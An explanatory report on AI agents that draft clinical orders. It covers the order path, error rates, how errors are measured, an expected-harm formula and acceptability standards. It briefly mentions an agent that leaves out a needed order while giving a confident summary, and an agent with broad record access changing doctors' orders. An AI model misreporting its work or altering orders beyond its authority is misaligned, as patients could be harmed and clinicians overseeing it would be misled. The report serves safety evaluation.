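# AI agents in clinical order entry: acceptable error rates, layered checks and human sign-off

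## The path of a clinical order and the place of an AI agent in it

A clinical order is an instruction in a patient's record to give a drug, run a test or make a referral. Hospital clinicians mostly write orders in an order entry system, the part of the electronic record that sends each order to the pharmacy, the laboratory or the ward. Software companies have recently begun to add AI agents to this step. These agents are programs built on large language models that read the record, or listen to the consultation, and write the order. In most products, a clinician has to approve the order before it takes effect.

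Anyone approving an order-entry agent needs to know how often it writes a wrong order and how many of those orders the hospital's other safeguards would stop. Both depend on where the agent acts between the decision and the patient, which is easiest to see by following one ordinary order.

### One potassium order, from decision to patient

Blood potassium is normally between about 3.5 and 4.4 mmol/L (Kurttila, Saano and Laaksonen, 2026, *Evaluating the Severity of Reported Potassium-Related Errors*). Levels that are too low or too high are dangerous because they can disturb the heart's rhythm. Suppose a patient on a general ward has a morning result of 3.1. *MedAgentBench* (2025), a set of test tasks for medical agents, includes a simple rule for ordering 10 milliequivalents (mEq, equal to mmol for potassium) of oral potassium for every 0.1 mmol/L below 3.5. The patient is 0.4 below, so the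 order should be for 40 mEq. Real hospitals have their own protocols, and a careful doctor would also check kidney function, because the kidneys clear potassium from the blood.

The doctor sees the result and writes the order. She has to get the drug, dose, frequency and duration right, according to *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019), a PSNet primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. She can also open the wrong chart, read yesterday's result, or overlook the potassium that a colleague ordered an hour ago. If she never sees the result, she doesn't write an order. *Comprehensive Analysis of a Medication Dosing Error Related to CPOE* (Horsky, Kuperman and Patel, 2005) reconstructs a serious potassium dosing error in a computerised system. *HIT*, a Fierce Healthcare news item from the time, reports that the patient, an elderly man with failing kidneys, received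 more than three times the maximum dose. It attributes the overdose to human error, badly designed screens and a lack of warnings.

Next, automated rules in the order entry system compare the order with the patient's record and trigger alerts for allergies, drug interactions or doses over the limit. These alerts only cover problems that someone has written a rule for, and clinicians who see alerts all day learn to click past them.

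A pharmacist then verifies the order, checking again for interactions and allergies, and can consider whether the dose makes sense for this patient. The pharmacist depends on the chart to judge the dose. HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026) describes an agent already used in this step at Advocate Health, a US hospital group. The agent reads the patient's history, medications and progress notes and writes a summary for the verifying pharmacist. A pharmacist who relies on the summary may well miss the kidney disease if the summary omits it.

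During dispensing, somebody picks the physical product, and errors with potassium are a known problem at this step, especially with its intravenous form. Kurttila and colleagues reviewed 440 potassium incidents reported by staff in Finnish intensive care units between 2007 and 2017, nearly all of them involving intravenous potassium. A wrong concentration accounted for 149 incidents. A wrong medicine accounted for another 105, mostly because someone had picked up an ampoule of potassium chloride instead of another drug. Only 19 were wrong doses. Staff filed these reports voluntarily, so the figures are more useful for identifying types of error than for estimating how often they occur.

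At the bedside, the nurse scans a barcode on the patient's wristband and another on the product, and software compares both with the order. *Warning! Overwrap Labeled Potassium Chloride 10 mEq/ 100 mL* (2025), a bulletin from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, describes how this check can miss a wrong product. A nurse took a potassium infusion from the ward's cabinet and scanned the outer wrap, whose label matched the order. The nurse then read the bag inside and found that it held twice the dose in half the volume, making it four times as concentrated.

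Giving the drug carries its own risks. Kurttila and colleagues say intravenous potassium should run no faster than 20 mmol an hour and be no stronger than 40 mmol/L through a peripheral line, the usual thin tube in the arm. The bag the American nurse expected, 10 mEq in 100 mL for a peripheral line, is above that concentration limit, at 100 mmol/L. Such limits vary from place to place, so any software that checks an order needs those of the hospital where the order is placed.

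The last step is monitoring, which for this patient means another blood test to see whether the 40 mEq worked. PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019) gives the example of a patient who goes home on furosemide, a drug that makes the body lose water and potassium, with no laboratory test arranged. Ten days later the patient is in the emergency department with acute kidney injury and critically low potassium.

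Several of these steps are checks, meaning automated or human components meant to catch a wrong order before it reaches the patient. They check different things. The barcode scan confirms that the product in the nurse's hand matches the order, so if the order is for 80 mEq and should have been for 40, the scan will pass it. That error can then be caught only by the alerts, the pharmacist or perhaps a nurse who notices that the dose is high. A missing order is even harder to catch, because most checks begin only once an order exists.

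### Errors, near misses and harm

The terms here are a little confusing because some describe what a person or program did and others describe what happened to the patient.

By PSNet's definition, an error can be a wrong action (commission) or a missing one that was needed (omission), provided that it causes a bad outcome or has significant potential to cause one. Ordering 400 mEq instead of 40 is an error of commission, and leaving the 3.1 untreated is an error of omission. An error need not cause harm. *About Medication Errors*, from NCC MERP, the US council that coordinates the reporting of medication errors, likewise counts any preventable event that "may cause or lead to inappropriate medication use or patient harm". The 400 mEq order is therefore still an error if a pharmacist stops it, and a fair count of an agent's errors has to include it.

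A near miss is an error that did not injure the patient, through either early detection or luck. This makes the category awkward for judging a safety system, because it includes both orders that a pharmacist stopped, where a check worked, and overdoses that the patient happened to tolerate, where every check failed.

An adverse drug event is an injury caused by a drug, whether or not anyone made an error. According to PSNet, about half are preventable. Counting adverse drug events is therefore a poor way to count errors. The count includes reactions to correctly ordered drugs, and it omits a patient whose heart rhythm fails because nobody ordered potassium, since the patient never received the drug.

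The index that NCC MERP (2022) publishes does separate errors that reached the patient from errors that did not. It has nine categories, here with potassium examples:

| Category | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances that could cause an error | Two strengths of potassium sit next to each other in the order menu |
| B | An error that did not reach the patient | The pharmacist stops an order for 400 mEq |
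| C | An error that reached the patient without harm | The patient takes a second 40 mEq by mistake and nothing happens |
| D | An error that reached the patient and called for monitoring to confirm no harm, or intervention to prevent it | The same, but the ward repeats the blood test to be sure |
| E | Possible contribution to temporary harm that needed intervention | Potassium rises too high and the patient needs a drug to lower it |
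| F | Possible contribution to temporary harm with a new or longer hospital stay | The patient stays two more days |
| G | Possible contribution to permanent harm | A strong infusion leaks from the vein and scars the hand |
| H | An error after which the patient needed intervention to sustain life | The heart stops and the team resuscitates the patient |
| I | Possible contribution to death | The resuscitation fails |

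A note under category B says that an error of omission does reach the patient. The untreated result of 3.1 therefore cannot be classed in the index as an intercepted error and belongs in category C or worse. The Finnish incidents suggest that this rule is sound, since one of the three that local head nurses graded as serious was an omission in which staff had ignored the laboratory values.

Grading harm is less exact than a nine-row table suggests. Kurttila and colleagues asked seven experts to regrade 47 of the Finnish incidents on a similar scale. The experts agreed with the head nurses on 25 of them and mostly graded the harm higher on the rest. Cohen's kappa was 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.76 for omitted medicines and slightly below zero for wrong concentrations. The panel was small, but a hospital that plans to judge an agent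 by the severity of its errors would do well to have more than one person grade them.

### How an agent reads and writes a record

A language model is a program that continues a text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. On its own it can produce the sentence "give 40 mEq of potassium", but it cannot look up a result or send anything to a pharmacy. An agent is a language model inside a second program that gives it tools. To use a tool, the model produces a tool call, which is a short structured piece of text that names a function and gives details such as the patient's number and the code for a test. The second program runs the function, adds the result to the model's input, and lets the model continue. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

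The functions for health records usually follow FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard for exchanging health data that the major record vendors support. FHIR divides a record into typed units. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), another test environment for medical agents, a laboratory result is an Observation, a drug order is a MedicationRequest, and a request for a test or a referral is a ServiceRequest. The agent fetches these with a GET request and creates new ones with a POST request.

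*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), which uses the MedAgentBench tasks, gives the agent nine FHIR functions and up to eight rounds. In each round the agent can send a GET, send a POST or finish. The potassium order would take about three:

1. The agent sends a GET for the patient's potassium results, using the standard laboratory code for serum potassium. The server returns the results with their dates.
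2. The model works out that 3.1 is 0.4 below the threshold and sends a POST that creates a MedicationRequest for 40 mEq by mouth.
3. The agent finishes, with a short summary for the clinician.

The model can make the same kinds of mistakes as the doctor. It can pick an older result from the list, put the wrong patient number into the call or get the arithmetic wrong. It can also finish without sending the POST, an omission error that a confident summary would make harder to notice. The instruction also gives a threshold and a dosing rule but doesn't mention kidney function, so an agent that follows it exactly will order 40 mEq even for a patient in kidney failure.

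Some agents do not use FHIR. They operate the record system's screens as a person would, by reading and clicking. *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* (Deans, 2026) quotes Brendan Keeler, an interoperability specialist, who pointed out that such software can sometimes reach more of a workflow than a programming interface allows. This is convenient for developers, but a safeguard that inspects only FHIR requests would not detect what these agents do on screen.

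### Three degrees of authority

Agents differ most, for safety purposes, in what happens to an order after the agent has written it.

An agent limited to drafting text can put "potassium 3.1, suggest 40 mEq by mouth" into a note, but the doctor has to write the order herself. An agent that prepares orders fills in the order form and queues it for sign-off, which is approval by an authorised person before the order takes effect. The doctor then only has to read and click, but the queue doesn't show her any order the agent should have proposed and didn't. An agent that issues orders alone sends the potassium order straight to the pharmacy, as an AI system in a Utah pilot does with prescription renewals.

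The technical difference between preparing an order and issuing it is small. A FHIR drug order has a status field whose valid values include "draft" and "active", and the same POST request can create either. The hospital system's permissions keep an agent at the lower level of authority, so it is worth asking a vendor where those permissions are set and who can change them.

*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer scale, from L0 for general information to L3 for supervised agents. Its example of L3 is an agent that assembles earlier results, drafts an order and queues it for sign-off. The scale has no level for an agent that issues orders alone.

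The main commercial products prepare orders. In February 2026 Oracle (2026) added order creation to its Clinical AI Agent in the United States. The software listens to the appointment and drafts orders for laboratory tests, imaging, new and refilled prescriptions and follow-up visits, which the physician reviews and approves. Oracle calls the drafts highly accurate but gives no error rate. Epic, Oracle's main rival in health record systems, released AI Charting the same month. It drafts the visit note and queues orders from the conversation, and seven healthcare organisations were using it at release, according to TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live*. Abridge (2025), which makes software that writes notes from clinical conversations, began an initial rollout of queued outpatient orders in June 2025.

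All three start from what the doctor says aloud, but Oracle's tool does more than transcribe it. When a clinician mentions a drug, the tool infers the likely dose, frequency and pharmacy from the patient's history, the doctor's habits and the organisation's standards, according to HLTH's *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent Adds Automated Order Creation Features* (2026). A doctor who says "let's top up the potassium" could find an order in the queue with a dose she never stated. Signing it is a prescribing decision, but she may check it only for transcription errors.

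Later releases have mostly extended agents to more tasks and systems. Oracle (2026) added billing codes, dictation and chart review in August. Pennic (2026) reports in *Heidi II Launches Autonomous Clinical Agents to Execute 10M Weekly Visit Tasks* that Heidi, which began with note-taking software, launched agents in October that work across a practice's calendar, record system, patient portal and email and present finished drafts for sign-off. The early uses are administrative, but one checks a whole list of patients for overdue laboratory tests, which is a search for omission errors. Users can save such a task to run automatically on a schedule.

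Epic's own agents have been able to carry out tasks in other companies' applications since October (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*), and the company is exploring agents for routine visits (Diaz, 2026, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*). In November an Epic executive said that outside agents would be able to connect to Epic's software in 2027 through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Deans reports that the executive gave no release month and did not specify which clinical functions those agents would be able to use, so it is still unclear whether they will be able to write orders.

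Hospitals may not have a full list of the agents they already run, and they cannot put checks on an agent they do not know about. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 health security and AI officials for Imprivata, a company that sells digital security and so has an interest in alarming figures. The survey found agents in production at 28% of organisations and in pilots or tests at another 44%, and 72% of respondents said that AI tools or agents were going into use without formal approval from the IT department. The survey covers agents of every kind, most of which probably never handle orders, but the risks Bettelheim lists include an agent with broad access to the record changing a doctor's orders.

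## Measuring how often orders are wrong today

A hospital can only judge an agent's error rate by comparing it with that of the people who write its orders now. Published rates are hard to use for this because they vary widely. *Prevalence, contributing factors, and interventions to reduce medication errors*, a systematic review of outpatient care, covers studies that found errors in 0% to 91% of prescribed drugs. Doctors' error rates almost certainly don't differ that much. Researchers count different things as errors and look for them in different ways, so a rate is only useful together with its method.

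### Hospital wards and general practice

The biggest British count is the EQUIP study, *An in depth investigation into causes of prescribing errors by foundation trainees* (Dornan, Ashcroft and colleagues, 2009). Ward pharmacists in north-west England checked 124,260 newly written drug orders on seven weekdays, about a month apart, and recorded the errors they found. Panels of clinicians and pharmacists then decided whether each reported error was genuine and how much harm it could have done.

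Ashcroft, Lewis and colleagues (2015) later published the results in a journal article, *Prevalence, Nature, Severity and Risk Factors for Prescribing Errors in Hospital Inpatients*, reporting errors in 10,986 orders, or 8.8%. They counted an order as an error if it unintentionally and significantly reduced the chance of timely, effective treatment or raised the risk of harm, compared with generally accepted practice. The panels graded 41% of the errors as minor, 52% as significant and 7% as serious or potentially life-threatening, which puts errors in the most severe group at roughly one in every 150 orders.

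Error rates varied widely by prescriber and type of order. Doctors in their second year after qualifying made errors in 10.2% of orders and consultants in 4.8%. (The 2009 report put consultants at 5.9%; the lower figure comes from a re-analysis of the same forms.) Orders written at admission were wrong 13.3% of the time, compared with 3.9% for orders that a doctor copied onto a fresh chart. An agent that only renews existing orders should therefore have to beat about 3.9%, since comparing it with the 8.8% average would make it look better than it is.

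More than a third of the errors were omissions, mostly regular medicines that nobody prescribed when the patient arrived. Ashcroft and colleagues added these missing orders to the denominator. The untreated potassium of 3.1 would belong in their category for drugs that were indicated but not prescribed, which has only 92 errors. That count may be low because such lapses are rare or because pharmacists seldom notice a missing order. The panels could reject false reports but could not add errors that the pharmacists had missed, so 8.8% is probably an underestimate.

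For *The prevalence and nature of prescribing and monitoring errors in English general practice* (Avery, Ghaleb and colleagues, 2013), four pharmacists read a year of past notes for a random 2% of patients at 15 practices, and a panel ruled on each suspected error. Of 6,048 prescription items, 296 (4.9%) involved a prescribing error or a missing blood test. Eleven errors were severe, and eight of those involved patients on the blood thinner warfarin whose last recorded clotting test was more than a year old.

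The same data give quite different error rates with different denominators. Missing blood tests affected 0.9% of all items but 6.9% of the 770 items that needed a test. *Investigating the prevalence and causes of prescribing errors in general practice*, a report from the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, says that one in eight patients in the sample had an error. Those 224 patients were nearly one in five of the patients who had received any drug. The panel also classed 427 cases as "suboptimal prescribing" rather than errors, so a stricter panel could have more than doubled the rate.

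Systematic reviews also give different error rates. The EQUIP team's own review of hospital studies, mostly American and British, found errors in a median of 7% of orders, with the middle half of the studies between 2% and 14%. *Global Prevalence and Associated Factors of Medication Errors in Hospitalized Pediatric Patients* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of children in hospital and found errors in 28% of prescriptions. Children's doses depend on weight, which gives doctors more chances to make mistakes. But the pooled studies include one from Malaysia with a rate of 1.5% and one from India with 65.6%, so the pooled average is not much use as a baseline for any particular hospital.

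### What order entry systems changed

Only three of the 20 EQUIP hospitals prescribed electronically, but nearly all the doctors an agent will be compared with do. The move from paper to order entry systems is also the closest precedent for adding an agent, and its results have been mixed.

*Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention* (1998) compared the same six units of a large hospital before and after the change. Its main measure, serious errors that reached the patient, fell by 55%, from 10.7 to 4.86 per 1,000 patient-days. Potentially harmful errors that injured nobody fell from 5.99 to 0.98, which accounted for about 86% of the improvement. Errors that did injure someone fell only from 4.69 to 3.88, a difference that chance could easily explain (P = 0.37).

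Radley, Wasserman and colleagues (2013), in *Reduction in medication errors in hospitals*, pooled nine American studies and estimated 7.9 errors per 100 drug orders without computerized order entry and 48% fewer with it, which would leave about four. They included only studies that used the same method to find errors before and after its introduction. In one of the nine, errors rose by 23%. They said it was unclear whether fewer errors meant less harm.

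The British data suggest a much smaller benefit. Ashcroft and colleagues found that the odds of an error were only 12% lower for electronic orders than for handwritten ones. They compared different hospitals rather than the same wards before and after the switch, and many of the errors they counted were drugs left out at admission, which a clearer order form does little to prevent.

Order entry systems also created errors. Koppel, Metlay, Cohen and colleagues (2005), in *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors*, surveyed 261 junior doctors at a teaching hospital, interviewed staff and watched them work. They identified 22 ways the system made errors more likely. For example, doctors mistook the pharmacy's list of stock strengths for a dosing guide. A doctor who sees that potassium comes in 20 mEq tablets might order 20 mEq for a patient who needs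 40. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) noted at the time, in its bulletin *Patient Safety/Quality*, that the study covered only one hospital and one product.

Such errors can persist even after staff have had years to learn the system. In *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors*, Raban, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2024) counted errors at an Australian children's hospital that had at least moderate potential for harm and that the order entry system had probably contributed to. There were 1.49 per 100 orders in the first weeks, 0.87 after a year and 1.11 after four years. The last figure was not significantly different from the first. By then these errors made up 43% of all prescribing errors of that severity, and 21 of the 26 that the pharmacists rated as major. A trial of an agent that ends after a few months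 could easily miss such problems.

### Wrong-patient orders

Software can find some wrong-patient orders in the record system's time-stamped log. For example, a doctor might order potassium for the wrong patient, notice, cancel the order and place it again for the right one. The retract-and-reorder measure, which Jason Adelman and colleagues developed, searches the log for orders that a clinician cancels within 10 minutes and then places for a different patient within the next 10. To test the measure, researchers telephoned clinicians soon after the flagged events and asked what had happened. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) reports that 76.2% of the flagged events were real wrong-patient orders.

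*A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) reports a year of such data from a large American health system. Among 21.4 million orders of all kinds, the search found 11,537 wrong-patient events, or about one in 1,900. In 112,114 cases, clinicians corrected a detail of an order, such as the dose or frequency, for the same patient within half an hour. They cancelled 4.7% of drug orders within that time but only 0.8% of other orders. These are rough indications of error, but they cover tests, which the studies of prescribing leave out.

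Because the search is automatic, it can find enough events for a large randomised trial. US guidance had recommended that record systems display only one patient's chart at a time, to prevent mix-ups. Adelman's team tested this on 3,356 clinicians, half of whom could open one chart at a time and half up to four. Wrong-patient orders occurred in 90.7 of every 100,000 ordering sessions in the restricted group and 88.0 in the other, which was not a significant difference, according to AHRQ's *Leveraging Health IT to Test Solutions*. The trial was a weaker test than its size suggests, because clinicians who could open four charts had only one open in two-thirds of their sessions.

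The measure counts only mistakes that the clinician notices and corrects within minutes, which seriously limits its use for judging an agent. If doctors read an agent's drafts less carefully than their own orders, they will cancel fewer of them, and the measured error rate will fall even as the true rate rises. Spector and colleagues also exclude computer-generated orders, so a hospital that copies their search unchanged could leave out all of the agent's orders.

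### From wrong orders to injured patients

Most wrong orders harm nobody, but it is hard to say how many do. GMC's *Causes of prescribing errors by foundation trainees*, a summary of EQUIP, reports that very few of the errors caused harm and that staff intercepted almost all of them. The forms Dornan and colleagues used in EQUIP had a space for actual harm, but pharmacists rarely filled it in, so the team could not analyse it. The severity grades describe the harm an error might have caused.

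Other studies start with injuries to patients and trace them back to errors. *A cluster randomized trial evaluating electronic prescribing in an ambulatory care setting* summarises the best-known one, which David Bates and colleagues published in 1995. They found 6.5 adverse drug events per 100 hospital admissions. The preventable share was 42% among serious and life-threatening events and 18% among milder ones. Errors in ordering accounted for 56% of the preventable events.

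For example, a hospital might have 20,000 admissions and 1,000,000 drug orders a year. This would be a large hospital, since the average American hospital has about 374,000 drug orders a year, based on estimates by Radley and colleagues.

1. At 8.8%, doctors write 88,000 wrong orders a year.
2. At 6.5 per 100 admissions, drugs injure patients 1,300 times.
3. If between 18% and 42% of these injuries are preventable, that makes 234 to 546.
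4. If 56% of those begin with the order, wrong orders cause about 130 to 310 injuries a year.

That is one injury for every 290 to 670 wrong orders. An agent that raised the error rate by one percentage point would add 10,000 wrong orders and, at the same ratio, 15 to 35 injuries.

The ratio of injuries to wrong orders depends heavily on the error rate used. The EQUIP team's review found a median of 52 errors per 100 admissions, which would mean only 10,400 wrong orders in this hospital. With the same number of injuries, there would be one for every 34 to 80 wrong orders, and 10,000 extra errors would injure roughly 125 to 300 people. This count of wrong orders is lower mainly because the hospital in the example writes 50 orders per admission, whereas the review's medians imply about seven. A hospital should use its own counts of orders and admissions, and ideally of injuries.

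Both ratios also depend on today's pharmacists and nurses, who catch some errors before they cause injuries. The same ratio would apply to an agent only if its errors were as dangerous as a doctor's and as easy to catch. The 1998 trial is a reason not to assume this, because serious errors fell by half while injuries hardly changed.

Even a low error rate can add up to large numbers across a whole country. Garrod and colleagues cite an estimate that medication errors in England take up 181,626 hospital bed-days a year, cost the health service over £98 million and cause or contribute to more than 1,700 deaths. The estimate covers all medication errors, including those in dispensing and giving drugs, so it doesn't show how many of the deaths began with a wrong order.

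### Comparing an agent and a doctor by the same method

If a doctor orders 80 mEq of potassium instead of 40, whether the error is counted depends on how errors are measured. A voluntary reporting system records it only if someone files a report. A pharmacist who reviews the chart against the laboratory results should find it. An observer at the bedside will count no error, because the observer, like the barcode scan, compares the dose only with the order. The retract-and-reorder search, in its broader form, finds the error only if the doctor corrects it herself within half an hour. If she never treats the low potassium at all, only chart review, of these methods, has much chance of finding the omission.

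Voluntary reports give by far the lowest counts. Raban and colleagues say these reports vastly underestimate medication errors, and Chen and colleagues excluded studies that relied on them alone. Direct observation finds many more errors, but mostly after the ordering stage. In one study of 36 institutions, 19% of 3,216 doses were wrong. Bates notes that about half of medication errors in two studies of inpatients occurred at the ordering stage, but that direct observation shows many also occur when staff give the drug.

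Tests on invented cases give different error rates. In *Comparing safety, performance and user perceptions of a patient-specific indication-based prescribing tool*, prescribers who entered test orders with their usual kind of system got 34 of 120 wrong (28.3%). With a tool that suggested orders for the patient's condition, they got 8 of 120 wrong.

| Source | How the researchers found errors | Denominator | Rate |
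|---|---|---|---|
| Ashcroft and colleagues | Pharmacists checked new orders on the ward | Drug orders, including omitted ones | 8.8% |
| Avery and colleagues | Pharmacists read a year of records | Prescription items in general practice | 4.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | Pooled studies, many of them record reviews | Prescriptions for children in hospital | 28% |
| Spector and colleagues | Software searched for cancelled and replaced orders | Electronic orders of all kinds | 0.05% (wrong patient only) |
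| The prescribing-tool study | Prescribers entered test orders | Test orders on the usual system | 28.3% |

Comparing error rates measured in different ways can easily make an agent look good or bad. A vendor could collect incident reports during a pilot, find errors in 0.2% of the agent's orders and claim that it is 44 times safer than the doctors in EQUIP. An agent that got 15% of simulated orders wrong would look worse than those doctors, even though human prescribers in the simulation above had a higher error rate than the agent. A hospital can't use either comparison to judge whether the agent is safer than its own staff.

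A fair comparison would take orders by the agent and by doctors from the same wards and weeks, for similar patients, and remove any sign of who wrote them. The same pharmacists would check all the orders against the chart, using one written definition of an error, and look for orders that should have been written but weren't. They would also grade the severity of each error, since an agent could make fewer errors overall but more of the dangerous ones.

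The hospital also has to choose when to count errors. Pharmacists can review the agent's drafts to measure its error rate, or review the orders doctors sign after reading those drafts to measure the combined error rate of doctor and agent. The combined rate is closer to what patients will experience. A doctor's own order has normally had no second reader when she signs it, so it is misleading to compare her unaided error rate with the rate for drafts that a colleague has already corrected and attribute the difference to the agent.

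## Deciding what error rate is acceptable

After a hospital has measured the agent and its own staff in the same way, it has to decide how many errors it will accept. A single percentage is a poor limit because it counts a late vitamin tablet the same as a fatal dose of potassium.

In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), researchers graded the failures of a language-model system that reviewed patients' drugs in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). If staff had followed the advice without checking it, 48.3% of the failures would have caused no harm, 43.5% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. One failure was potentially severe because the system recommended stopping verapamil at once, without recognising that the patient needed it to control their heart rate. The researchers warn that changes to long-term drugs may be less dangerous than emergency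 prescribing, so a hospital shouldn't expect failures on its wards to be as mild.

Severity also depends on the direction of the error and on the patient. The scoring rules in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* put a tenfold overdose in the highest of four levels of potential harm and a tenfold underdose one level below. They also put failing to replace magnesium in the highest level if the patient's magnesium is under 1.0 mg/dL. Clinicians have not reviewed these rules, but any hospital would need similar ones.

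### The expected-harm formula

A hospital can take severity into account by estimating how many patients the agent's errors will injure:

**Expected injuries per year = N × Σ (e × m × h)**

N is the number of orders the agent drafts in a year. For each level of severity, e is the share of drafts with an error at that level, m is the share of those errors that every check misses, and h is the chance that an error that reaches the patient causes an injury. The hospital multiplies e, m and h for each level, and Σ is the sum of the results.

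Suppose an agent drafts 100,000 drug orders a year, a tenth of the orders in the large hospital described earlier. The rates in this table are invented to show the arithmetic:

| Severity | Error rate (e) | Wrong drafts | Share passing the checks (m) | Errors reaching patients | Chance of injury (h) | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 4% | 4,000 | 50% | 2,000 | 0.1% | 2 |
| Moderate | 2% | 2,000 | 20% | 400 | 2% | 8 |
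| Severe | 0.5% | 500 | 2% | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| Total | 6.5% | 6,500 | | 2,410 | | 13 |

That is one injury for every 500 wrong drafts, which is within the range estimated earlier for doctors' orders. Suppose a competing agent makes half as many minor errors and twice as many severe ones. It would injure 15 patients instead of 13 and let 20 severe errors through instead of 10, even though its overall error rate is lower, at 5%.

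The total counts a day of nausea and a cardiac arrest as one injury each, so the hospital also needs a separate limit for the worst errors. Suppose it allows at most 10 severe errors a year to reach patients, or 1 in 10,000 orders. An agent that errs severely in 0.5% of drafts makes 500 such errors a year, so the checks together may miss only 10, or 2%. If the agent erred severely in 1% of drafts, the checks could miss only 1% of those errors. At 0.1% they could miss 10%, and at 0.01% the hospital would meet its limit without any checks.

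Even a 2% miss rate is too high if the hospital means "at most 10" literally. It gives an average of 10 severe errors a year, and chance alone would push the count above 10 in about four years out of ten. To stay within the limit in 95% of years, the hospital would need an average of about six, or a miss rate of at most 1.2%. This assumes that the errors are independent. If they tend to cluster, the average has to be lower still.

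Omission errors need their own rows in the table. If nobody notices that an order is missing, m is 100%, and an agent that leaves out a vital order in 1 of every 10,000 cases uses up the whole allowance. Omissions accounted for most of the severe errors in *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which tested language models on clinical consultations.

Severity estimates are probably the weakest part of the calculation. Most harm scales grade what happened to the patient, but a draft that a pharmacist stops has no outcome to grade. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) mentions a scale by Dean and Barber that scores potential harm instead. But potential harm is hard to judge. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), clinicians agreed less about harm than about whether a diagnosis or decision was acceptable. An AI judge rated 50% of decisions potentially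 unsafe, compared with 23.5% under the clinicians' standard. A hospital using such a judge could overestimate the number of dangerous drafts by a factor of two.

### Four possible standards

The limit of 10 severe errors is an example, and people disagree about how to choose such a number.

A hospital could require only that the agent do no worse than its clinicians. Patients would then be as safe as they are today, and doctors would save time. At the EQUIP rate, doctors would make about 670 of the most severe errors in 100,000 orders. If the checks missed 2% of those, about 13 would reach patients, so a limit of 10 is slightly stricter than matching clinicians.

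The result depends heavily on who the clinicians are. *Insights on the Current State and Future Outlook of AI*, an interview study, quotes an expert who would reject an algorithm that scored 0.94 if clinicians scored 0.96, but accept one that scored 0.68 if they scored 0.58. (The score measures how well a test separates two groups, such as sick and healthy people, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.) This standard makes sense if those clinicians are the only alternative. But a hospital with poor prescribing could also train its doctors or hire another pharmacist, so its bad record is not a good reason to buy a mediocre agent.

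The comparison also has to reflect the technology already in use. Johner Institute's *Risk acceptance matrix / risk assessment matrix*, a consultancy guide, gives a hypothetical example of an intensive care unit where one in every 10,000 manual drug and dose decisions ends in a fatal error. New dosing software must not do worse than that. If most units already use software that has reduced the rate to one in 100,000, the new software has to match that lower rate. An order-entry agent should therefore be compared with a doctor who has an order entry system and its alerts.

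Requiring the agent to be clearly better than clinicians leaves a margin for errors that testing has missed. Severe errors are rare, and reviewers who find none in 600 drafts can be only about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.5%. But the hospital may then turn down an agent that is just as safe as its clinicians and would save them hours of work.

A fixed ceiling is the easiest standard to audit because it doesn't require measuring doctors' error rates first. It also protects patients in places where current practice is bad. Another expert in the interview study wanted AI systems to be right at least 99.5% of the time. That would still allow 500 wrong orders in 100,000. If all of them were severe, this would match the agent in the example above.

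British safety practice is instead to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Safehand's *ALARP in digital health* (2018), by a consultant in clinical safety, traces the idea to a 1949 court case against the National Coal Board. The first safeguards usually remove a lot of risk and later ones remove less, until any further improvement would take disproportionate effort or create a new risk elsewhere. A hospital that had met its limit of 10 would still have to add a simple dose rule if the rule would stop three more severe errors a year. Safehand warns that neither inconvenience nor a lack of money is a good enough excuse. ALARP is not enough on its own, because a risk can be as low as reasonably practicable and still be too high.

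Combining the standards is therefore better. A hospital can cap severe errors at or below the number that reach patients now, compare the agent with its clinicians on milder errors, and keep reducing the risk below both limits where practicable.

### ISO 14971 and the NHS standards

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, including software that counts as a device. The standard requires manufacturers to identify hazards, estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, control the risks and keep monitoring them after release. AAMI (2019), an American association for medical technology, adopted the current 2019 edition word for word, and Singapore Standards eShop's *SS ISO 14971:2020* (2020) lists an identical national version as current.

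The standard requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify the levels. One vendor could comply with a limit of 10 severe errors and another with a limit of 100, so a hospital should ask to see the criteria as well as the certificate. The standard also lets manufacturers use different criteria for individual risks and for the overall risk that remains, which matters for an agent that can fail in many ways. If each of 20 hazards caused one severe error a year, each might look acceptable on its own, but together they would cause 20, double the hospital's limit of 10.

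Guidance for language models is still missing. In June 2026, ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2, a specification on applying the standard to machine learning, but it excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI (ISO, 2026). Work on revising the general guidance, last published in 2020, began in July, according to *Medical devices*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body.

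According to the Johner Institute, European law requires manufacturers to reduce every risk as far as possible, even one that ISO 14971 would let them accept as it is. The institute also says that manufacturers may not multiply severity by probability and apply one cut-off to the result. A former reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) disputes this in the comments on the institute's article, saying the FDA accepts such multiplication. Even where this is allowed, a single cut-off could let many avoided minor injuries make up for an extra death.

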